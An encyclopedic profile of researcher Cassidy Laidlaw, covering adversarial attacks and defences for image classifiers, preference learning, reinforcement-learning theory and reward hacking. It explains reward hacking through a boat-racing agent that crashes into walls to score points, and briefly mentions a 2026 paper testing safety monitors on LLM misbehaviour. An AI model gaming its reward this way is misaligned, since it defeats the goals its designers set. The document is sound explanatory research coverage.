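# Cassidy Laidlaw: career and research, from adversarial robustness at Maryland to AI alignment at Berkeley

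## Education, advisers and positions

Cassidy Laidlaw is a machine-learning researcher who began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 2020. He works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He is best known for his papers on reward hacking and assistance games. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its designers gave it but does badly at the job they intended. Assistance games are a way of training an assistant to help someone whose goal it must infer as it goes. Before Berkeley, he studied adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

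Cassidy Laidlaw's author page on ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has 22 entries up to 2025. Eleven are workshop papers, most of them early versions of papers he later published in full. The other eleven appeared at the main conferences, and he is first author of eight of them.

### Maryland and the Max Planck Institute

Laidlaw studied at the University of Maryland from 2014 to 2018 and took a double degree in computer science and mathematics. From May 2017 to January 2018, he interned with Michael Black, a computer vision researcher, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The internship led to one paper, *Capture, Learning, and Synthesis of 3D Speaking Styles*, which appeared in 2019 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. It presents a neural network that animates a 3D model of a face to match recorded speech. Laidlaw is the third of its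 five authors, after Daniel Cudeiro and Timo Bolkart, and he has not published on faces since.

From April 2019 to September 2020, Laidlaw did research at Maryland with the computer scientist Soheil Feizi, in a post he calls "post-undergraduate" on his résumé. He and Feizi wrote two papers on adversarial examples, the second with Sahil Singla. The second paper appeared at a 2021 conference, when Laidlaw was already at Berkeley.

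### Berkeley and CHAI

At Berkeley he joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Russell is a professor of computer science and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard AI textbook. He believes a machine should assume it does not fully know people's goals and learn about them from what people do, rather than take a fixed objective as given. Much of Laidlaw's later work addresses some part of that programme.

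The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists faculty from Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, including two professors of psychology. It also lists philosophers, economists and sociologists. According to his entry, Laidlaw started in autumn 2020 and is interested in human-AI cooperation, learning human preferences, and robustness. The entry also lists a National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) Fellowship, through which the US Department of Defense funds doctoral study.

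### The ideas behind the later work

The move to Berkeley was also a change of subject, and the new subject has its own vocabulary.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system finds itself in some situation, which the field calls a state. It takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which it picks its actions: formally π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

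J(π, R) = E[ R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where R is the reward function and the average runs over everything that might happen in T steps if the system follows π. Typically the system starts out acting more or less at random, and the training algorithm makes an action more likely if a better total than expected followed it. Nobody shows the system the right move. It gets only the score, and an early action may pay off hundreds of steps later, which is a large part of why the method is hard to get working and hard to analyse.

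Laidlaw's short talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025) began with the field's standard example, a boat-racing game. The boat was supposed to finish laps of the course, but its reward was points, and it learned to collect them by crashing into the wall repeatedly.

In the boat example, the true reward R is finishing laps, which is what the designer wants. The proxy reward R̃ is points, a measurable substitute on which the system trains. Training increases J(π, R̃), and the designer hopes that J(π, R) will increase too, but with the boat it did not.

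A designer could probably train on the true reward for a boat race, but nobody knows how to do that for a helpful answer or a considerate driver. In the talk, Laidlaw described the true reward as something "you can't really write down and optimize directly". He also pointed out that the proxy has to be a sensible one. If a designer optimises a number that has nothing to do with the goal and gets nothing useful, we would not necessarily call that reward hacking. It is difficult to say exactly what makes a proxy sensible, and his own definition starts from that question.

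One way to get a better proxy is to learn it from people. Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, or from their comparisons of one thing with another. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every option a hidden score u and assumes that people tend to pick the option with the higher score, with some noise:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

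If two options have equal scores, the model predicts that people choose each one half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and if A's score is higher by 2, about 88%. Learning means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

The formula models every choice of a lower-scoring option as a random error. But a person may make the same mistake every time, and two people may want different things. An algorithm that treats these patterns as random can draw the wrong conclusion from good data. Laidlaw has papers on both problems, from 2022 and 2024.

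Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines all these pieces, and it is how preference learning reached chatbots. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, commonly with the formula above. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that score highly on that function. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the policy is the language model.

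The learned reward function is a proxy, just as the points were. It stands in for the raters' judgement, and there is little reason to trust it on answers very unlike the ones they compared. For that reason developers commonly subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting point, and maximise

J(π, R̃) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT).

The KL divergence measures how differently the two policies behave, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Laidlaw calls the fine-tuned model π_SFT a reference policy, meaning the baseline behaviour to compare the result against. In his 2025 talk, he said the standard penalty "seems to work okay", then argued for a different one.

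### Russell, Dragan and the question of advisers

Laidlaw names only Russell as his adviser on his résumé, but his publications suggest that Anca Dragan also advised him. Dragan is an associate professor in the same Berkeley department and runs the InterACT Lab, which works on algorithms for robots that interact with people. She has also directed AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

In the ML Anthology list, Laidlaw's first paper from Berkeley, on learning preferences from uncertain decisions (2021), has Russell as its only co-author. The next, on modelling people who make systematic mistakes (2022), has only Dragan. Both are co-authors on the two papers about the theory of reinforcement learning (2023 and 2024) and the assistance-games paper (2025), while the reward-hacking paper (2025) has Dragan without Russell. The list therefore includes four conference papers with Russell and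 five with Dragan. Dragan is listed last on all five of hers, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the senior researcher who oversaw the project.

Joint supervision by Russell and Dragan would not have been unusual. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a Berkeley dissertation, lists them as committee co-chairs. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists both as advisers to Micah Carroll, who started his PhD in the same autumn as Laidlaw. Laidlaw's entry there mentions no adviser, though many nearby entries do.

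Dragan seems to have supervised a good part of the research, whether or not she was formally a co-adviser. The résumé is the only direct evidence about her formal role. The committee page of a dissertation would settle the question.

### Other collaborators

Shivam Singhal worked with Laidlaw and Dragan on reward hacking. The three presented a first version of this work at workshops in 2023 and the full paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. In between, they wrote a workshop paper on overseeing AI systems when human feedback is unreliable.

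In 2025, Laidlaw published a paper with Yaowen Ye, its first author, and Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches statistics and computer science at Berkeley. The paper is about training language models under weak supervision, where the people or models supplying the labels and comparisons often get them wrong.

Anand Siththaranjan entered the PhD programme a year after Laidlaw, with Russell and the control theorist Claire Tomlin as his advisers, and brought an interest in economics and control theory. He is first author of the 2024 paper on hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is not available to the learning system, such as who is judging and by what criterion. The third author is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose Berkeley dissertation Russell and Dragan had co-chaired. According to his home page, Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic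 Alignment Group. He is the only senior co-author of Laidlaw's alignment papers up to 2025 who was working outside Berkeley.

The assistance-games paper has eight authors, the most of any paper in the index. Besides Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, they are Eli Bronstein, Timothy Guo, Dylan Feng, Lukas Berglund and Justin Svegliato, a research scientist at CHAI. Feng was later joint first author of a paper with Srivastava and colleagues (2026). *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tested whether safety monitors detect kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. Laidlaw is listed last, after Dragan. If the paper follows the usual convention of listing supervisors last, he had by then moved from doing the experiments to supervising them.

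### Position in 2026

That preprint by Feng and colleagues, dated 26 May 2026, is also the latest dated first-hand evidence of where Laidlaw works. It lists his affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, and includes his Berkeley email address.

Later evidence is weaker. In September 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) still listed him among its current PhD students. His own profile on the social network Bluesky still described him as a PhD student in a July 2026 copy on Flashes, an app for viewing Bluesky. Such pages can be out of date, and CHAI's plainly were. Its entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo says she will move to Princeton in July 2018, and Laidlaw's entry does not mention reward hacking, on which he had been publishing since 2023.

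CHAI's student list has the same problem. It includes Jessy Lin and Hanlin Zhu as current students, but both appear in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses. BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI Research lab's graduate showcase, lists Zhu as going to OpenAI and Niklas Lauffer, whom CHAI also lists as a current student, as going to Google DeepMind.

Laidlaw was at Berkeley in late May 2026, probably still as a PhD student in his sixth year. He is in neither the thesis list nor the showcase, and no later employer is on record, which weakly suggests that he was still a student in the first half of 2026. This evidence is not conclusive. The thesis list dates from mid-June, so he may have filed in the summer or autumn, and it covers only 2026, so he may have filed in 2025. An affiliation on a preprint could also be that of a postdoctoral researcher.

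## Attacks and defences for image classifiers, 2019 to 2021

Adversarial examples work on nearly every image classifier: changes too slight for anyone to notice can make a network label a dog as a cat. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's task as finding an altered image x̃ such that

g(x̃) ≠ g(x) and x̃ ∈ t(x).

Here g is the classifier, x is the original image and t(x) is the threat model, the set of altered images that the attacker may use. An image that meets both conditions is an adversarial example. Ideally t(x) would contain exactly the altered images that people cannot tell apart from x. Nobody knows how to specify that set, so researchers use a simpler one.

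Researchers usually limit how much an attacker can change the pixel values. The attacker adds a number δᵢ to each value in the image and has to keep the whole list of changes small. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no single value may change by more than ε, commonly 8/255, which is eight steps on the scale of 0 to 255 that computers use for colour. The ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Under either limit, the permitted images form a ball around the original, called an ℓp ball.

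The standard defence, adversarial training, is built on the threat model:

minimise over θ: E[ max over x̃ ∈ t(x) of loss(g_θ(x̃), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. At each step an attack searches t(x) for the version of the image that the network gets most wrong, and the network trains on that version. It learns to cope with the inside of the ball, and nothing in the formula rewards it for coping with anything else. Yet plenty of invisible alterations lie outside. If we shift a picture of a black fence against a white sky sideways by one pixel, nobody will notice, but the values along the edges jump by up to 255 steps, about thirty times the usual limit.

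### Recolouring

*Functional Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, added another family of alterations from outside the ball. A pixel-wise attack changes each of an image's features separately, while a functional attack applies one function f to all of them:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

If the function f turns a certain red into a lighter red, every pixel of that red changes in the same way. This preserves edges and shading, so each pixel's colour can change more before anyone notices. ReColorAdv, the version for colours, treats each pixel as a point in a three-dimensional colour space. It defines f on a grid of points in that space and interpolates between them.

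Laidlaw and Feizi put two limits on f. No colour may move more than a set distance. In the ordinary red-green-blue scheme they allowed about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual pixel limit. The other limit is on smoothness: neighbouring colours a and b have to move in nearly the same direction, so the attack pays a penalty that grows with

‖(f(a) − a) − (f(b) − b)‖.

In CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see, the grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, while an image in the CIFAR-10 dataset has only 1,024 pixels. Without the smoothness penalty, a single function could therefore change many of those pixels almost independently. Laidlaw and Feizi found that, even with the penalty, too fine a grid for brightness could turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple.

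They also proved that recolouring and pixel-wise changes together can produce images that neither can produce alone. The proof uses greyscale images and an f that multiplies every pixel by the same number. Suppose the pixel-wise limit is 0.03, the rescaling limit is 10%, and two pixels both have brightness 0.8. Darkening the image by 10% brings both to 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first then gives 0.75 and 0.72. Pixel-wise changes alone could not do this, because the second pixel changed by 0.08. Rescaling alone could not do it either, because it keeps equal pixels equal. The same argument works in general if at least one pixel is brighter than the ratio of the pixel-wise limit to the rescaling limit, which is 0.3 here.

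The theorem proves only that the combined set is larger. It leaves open whether the extra images fool a classifier or escape notice. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, addressed the first question. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly; guessing would get 10%. StAdv is an attack by other researchers that bends an image slightly, and TRADES is a stronger form of training designed for the pixel-wise limit.

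| Training | No attack | Pixel-wise | StAdv | ReColorAdv | ReColorAdv + pixel-wise | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against pixel-wise | 84.8 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 50.6 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Against StAdv | 82.7 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 45.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Against all three | 88.9 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 17.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
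| TRADES | 84.4 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 59.2 | 22.0 | 5.7 |

Training against StAdv gave almost no protection from pixel-wise changes, and training against ReColorAdv gave little protection from either of the other two attacks. Recolouring alone was the weakest of the three, and a network trained against pixel-wise changes resisted it better than one trained against recolouring. But adding recolouring to pixel-wise changes lowered the accuracy of TRADES from 53.6% to 22.0%. Training against all three attacks at once hardly helped, and converting the images to greyscale first did not help at all.

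Laidlaw and Feizi relied on LPIPS, a computed measure of how different two images look, to estimate whether people would notice the changes. By that measure, combining the attacks added little visible change and sometimes reduced it. They first had people judge such images in their 2020 paper with Sahil Singla.

### The option to abstain

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi), a preprint from later in 2019, lets the classifier decline to answer, because a self-driving car unsure about an object can stop or ask a person to take over. The attacker then succeeds only by forcing a wrong answer, but abstaining on an ordinary image counts as an error. The method, CARL, adds "abstain" as one more class and trains the network to give either the right label or an abstention on attacked images. One version labelled 64.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, abstained on 34.3% and got 1.3% wrong,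 and an attacker with a choice of six attacks could still force a wrong answer on 28.2%. That is only slightly better than the paper's simple baseline, which abstains whenever an image lies close to the boundary between two classes (62.9% correct, 29.2% forced wrong), although the baseline is much slower because it has to run an attack on every image it classifies. Abstaining on a third of ordinary images is a serious drawback. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) later showed that, for two-class problems, gaining robustness through abstention always worsens performance on ordinary inputs, however one chooses when to abstain.

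### Perceptual adversarial training

Training against one kind of alteration after another is not a promising plan if each new kind defeats the defences built for the old ones. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi instead tried to approximate the ideal threat model, the set of all alterations that people cannot see. They presented the work at ICLR in 2021.

They used LPIPS again, this time as the definition of "small". To compute it, one feeds both images to an image-classifying network and compares what happens inside. Let φ(x) be the list of the network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate. The distance is then

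d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

and the threat model contains every image with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with this set in place of the ℓp ball. The network that measures distance can be a separate one, for which the authors used an older classifier called AlexNet, or the very network in training, in which case the measure changes as training goes on.

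The difficulty is the search. An attacker who strays outside an ℓ∞ ball can simply clip each pixel back to the limit, but there is no such shortcut when a neural network sets the boundary. The stronger of the paper's two attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), therefore maximises

L(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε),

where L is high when the classifier is wrong. The second term is a penalty for straying too far from the start, a device that returns in Laidlaw's work on reward hacking. The attack begins with a small λ, multiplies it by ten whenever the result ends up outside the limit, and finally pulls the image back inside. PAT uses a quicker version that skips the repeated rounds and the last step.

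All of this depends on LPIPS matching human perception, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image, and answered whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each. When the images were identical, people called them different only 4.1% of the time. Across the attacks, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. In their conference slides, Laidlaw and colleagues give 0.88 for plain ℓ2 distance, so the older measure also had some value. These correlations are between averages for whole attacks, so either measure could still misjudge particular images.

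In the study, 42% of answers for ReColorAdv were "different" at a limit of 0.06, which Laidlaw and Feizi had used in 2019 for CIELUV. The pixel-wise, compression-based and bending attacks scored 11% to 17% at their middle settings. The recolouring was probably easier to see than the first paper suggested, although the images and classifiers were not the same as in 2019.

The table below shows the CIFAR-10 results, again in percent correct. The last column counts only images that the classifier gets right under all four attacks.

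| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| Against the worst of all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| PAT, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

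PAT was trained without any of these four attacks, but its self-measured version matched the network trained on all four and took about a quarter of the time to train. The gain was bigger on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in a hundred classes. There, PAT classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five unseen attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained against a single attack.

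Laidlaw and his co-authors explain this by noting that LPIPS puts very different alterations on one scale. An ℓp ball would have to be enormous to include a bent or recoloured image, and a network trained on all of it would perform poorly. In LPIPS, the same images lie at similar distances from the originals, so one moderate limit covers them. PAT even beat training on StAdv itself, 64.5% to 53.9%, but this seems to be mostly because of the size of the changes, since a network trained on StAdv at double strength reached 76.1%.

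The table also shows two drawbacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks works far better if those are the only attacks expected, and the AlexNet version loses 23 points of accuracy on ordinary images. "Unseen" is also narrow here, because every attack in the test makes changes that are meant to be hard to see. The threat model excludes plainly visible changes, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

PAT's results against LPA are more worrying. The AlexNet version had trained on changes up to distance 1, but when LPA searched only up to distance 0.5, the network classified 9.8% of images correctly, no better than guessing. On ImageNet-100, the best accuracy was 2.4%. The quick attack used in training probably misses many of the images that the slower one finds. PAT therefore made networks much harder to fool with the attacks in use in 2020, but they still failed almost completely against a thorough search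 of the changes it was supposed to protect against.

### Can the measure be fooled?

LPIPS uses a neural network to approximate human sight. Because adversarial examples can fool neural networks, an attacker can optimise against LPIPS itself.

LPIPS could fail by rating an image as close to the original when people see an obvious difference, among other ways. Laidlaw and colleagues do not address the objection directly, but their human study is relevant because it included images that their two attacks had optimised up to the LPIPS limit. At the middle setting, people noticed 9% of the changes from one attack and 27% of those from LPA. At the largest setting, they noticed 25% and 45%. For an ℓ2 attack, the figures were 12% at the middle setting and 51% at the largest. LPA may have exploited LPIPS a little at the middle setting, but it did not find a way to make glaring changes within the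 LPIPS limit.

The opposite failure, in which an image looks the same to people but has a large LPIPS distance, is worse for the defence because the image lies outside the threat model and PAT never trains on it. The study provides little evidence about this failure, since none of its attacks were designed to increase the LPIPS distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks in *Towards Adversarially Robust Perceptual Similarity Metrics* and found that small pixel-wise changes can make the distance large. They then used adversarial training to make the measure itself more robust.

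Hardening a network against attack can make it match human judgement less closely. In the 2020 version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training tracked human judgement with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85, and adversarially trained ones with only 0.61 to 0.70. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) is more encouraging. It uses hardened versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, to build measures that resist attack better than earlier ones. It also confirms that LPIPS and a newer measure, DreamSim, are not robust.

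Later defences, some of them built on PAT, have surpassed the accuracy figures from 2021, but the 2025 paper still describes virtually all vision systems based on neural networks as vulnerable under several threat models. It describes adversarial training as the main defence that works across tasks. Its experiments concern measures of similarity, so they don't show how well current classifiers withstand attacks that weren't used in training.

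## Human preferences and the theory of reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2024

At Berkeley, Laidlaw moved from studying errors in image classifiers to studying human errors. The Bradley–Terry formula treats human errors as random, and much of his work from 2021 to 2024 is about what to do when they are not. Two other papers from this period are about why reinforcement learning succeeds on some tasks and fails on others.

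### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that an observer can learn more about a person's preferences from decisions made under uncertainty. The paper studies inverse decision theory, in which an observer sees the evidence and the yes-or-no decisions and tries to infer how bad the decision-maker considers each kind of mistake. For example, an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack could treat unnecessarily or miss a heart attack. If the tests are conclusive, every competent doctor decides the same way, so an observer learns nothing about how this doctor weighs the two mistakes. In doubtful cases, doctors who weigh them differently will decide differently.

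Only the relative costs matter, so let a false alarm cost c and a miss cost 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), that is, when q ≥ c.

A rational doctor's threshold for treatment is therefore c. If she treats one patient at q = 0.35 and declines to treat another at q = 0.25, c is between 0.25 and 0.35, so she considers a miss roughly two to three times as bad as a false alarm. Treating a patient at q = 0.99 shows only that c is at most 0.99, which rules out very few values.

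How many decisions the observer needs depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases around c. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also proved that if every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough.

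The method can still work if the doctor doesn't use the evidence well, for example if she is in a hurry and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recompute the probabilities from those two measurements and find c as before. An observer who doesn't know which measurements she uses can still recover c under an extra technical condition, but the number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The observer can also test for fairness by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance and checking whether the two values differ.

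The method's main limitation is that it assumes the observer knows the true probabilities and the doctor minimises expected loss given what she looks at. If she mistakes a 30% risk for a 50% one, the method will treat her misjudgement as a preference. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not follow expected-utility theory, and they leave that problem and sequences of decisions to later work.

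### People who repeat their mistakes

The standard model of behaviour over time is Boltzmann rationality, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two options. It makes the probability of a whole course of action proportional to e raised to β times its total reward, where a higher β means a more rational person. Oddly, this implies that once we know the reward and the current situation, the person's earlier actions don't help predict what they will do next.

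Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the problem with someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, with high confidence. Their alternative puts the probabilities on policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)).

Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person now has one policy and sticks to it. After each observed action, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each policy by the chance that it would have produced that action. In a made-up example, the walker either takes A on 90% of days or takes B on 90% of days, and the second policy is four times as likely at the outset because B is shorter. The predicted chance of A starts at 26%, then rises to 65% after one walk along A and to 90% after four.

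The space of policies is enormous for realistic tasks, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network. The network takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training favours both high reward and variety among the policies. They then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. The method requires knowing the reward, but it doesn't need human data.

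They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players in the same kitchens, and it adapted to each player within a game of about three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move, the model began to predict that move.

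The evidence on cooperation is weaker. AI partners trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than partners trained with Boltzmann rationality, but they were tested with a simulated human teammate. Partners that could remember the teammate's earlier actions did about as well as partners that could not, which is a difficulty for a model based on the idea that earlier actions matter. The paper suggests that policies with memory may be harder to train.

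The authors also hoped that the model would improve the learning of rewards from behaviour. A model that can't explain what people do when the reward is known is unlikely to find the right reward when it is unknown. That argument is sound, but the paper did not test the model on learning rewards. Two years later Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, still described the approach as promising "if successful", and tried a simpler change in which β varies between situations.

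### The effective horizon

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy or the values of actions, can master one game and fail at another. Theorists had trouble explaining when it would succeed. If a task has A possible actions at each of T steps, it has A^T possible action sequences. In the worst case only one of them earns a reward, so a system that explores at random may have to try nearly all of them. Yet the most common algorithms explore at random and often work.

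In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found that the success of PPO, a popular deep learning algorithm, was related to the rewards earned by acting at random. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then choosing every later action at random. Always choosing the action with the highest Q was optimal in 104 of their 155 test environments. PPO solved 80 of those 104 environments and only 15 of the other 51.

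To turn this into a measure of difficulty, they defined a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes the game at random m times after each one, and averages the scores. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on. This takes T²·A^k·m steps of play in total. If m_k is the smallest m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

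H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and the total becomes T²·A^H. The exponent is H where the worst case has T.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case formula gives a bound of more than 10²⁵ training steps. The paper shows that H is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million. PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the new bound is still far too high, but it is much closer than the worst-case one.

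The definition also distinguishes a delayed reward from a rare one. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about as large as T. H is small if every correct action earns a point, even if the game awards all the points at the end, because the random playouts also run to the end.

The 155 environments came from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles. All were deterministic, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. Laidlaw and his colleagues listed every reachable state in each environment, tens of millions in some cases, to calculate the theoretical bounds exactly. Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the number of steps PPO needed was 0.81. For DQN it was 0.74. The best earlier bound had correlations of 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. The correlation between the two algorithms' results was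 0.77.

The new bound was only slightly better than two older ones at predicting whether DQN would solve an environment at all (86% accuracy against 85%). Laidlaw and his coauthors also tested reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. The effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's learning time better than the best older bound did (a correlation of 0.48 against 0.20), but it did worse for DQN (0.35 against 0.70).

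A system can memorise a sequence of moves in a deterministic game. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, prevented this by giving each of 155 environments a 25% chance at every step of repeating the previous action. GORP, which learns a fixed sequence, solved only 26. Its successor, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action (Q), so it can act in states it has never seen. It then improves the estimates by looking a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. DQN or PPO also solved every environment that SQIRL did. SQIRL's learning times had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48.

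This is good evidence that the standard algorithms succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL. It is less useful for predicting how they will do on a new task, because calculating H exactly requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has in advance. Laidlaw and his coauthors also had to tune SQIRL separately for each environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding and do not claim that it is practical.

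A later result on language models has the same form. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats a mathematical solution as a sequence of choices that ends in a right or wrong answer, and proves that acting greedily on the random policy's Q is optimal there. Q is the chance of reaching a right answer by continuing at random, so any choice with a positive Q leaves a right answer within reach. The optimal choices can still be hard to find. Acting greedily on this Q is also optimal in the game where only one sequence earns anything, but the effective horizon there is as large as it can be.

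### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the last of these papers, *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) returned to preference learning, this time with feedback from many people. They asked what happens when developers fit a single score to judgements that depend on hidden context, such as who is judging. The value of an option a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the system has to learn a score that depends only on a.

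They proved that the standard Bradley–Terry method then ranks options by Borda count, an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. If people compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
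|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to B. The fitted scores imply that people choose B over A 63% of the time, but they actually do so 45% of the time. This happens because the best fit makes each answer's predicted average match its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual averages.

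B may not be the wrong answer, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of people put A last. A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them. A chatbot trained to maximise average utility would include them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has. But the standard method ranks the options correctly if the hidden context adds the same kind of noise to each.

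Borda count also rewards lying. If the 55% who like A best pretend to rank B last, the averages become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues that is approximately strategyproof, meaning raters can gain little by misreporting.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit the 2023 paper with restating the result for RLHF. They also show how much the result depends on its idealised setting. Many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority choice. The method then ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which would put A first in the example above. The theorem also assumes that each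 answer's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model scores all answers with one set of parameters. With that restriction, a model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them.

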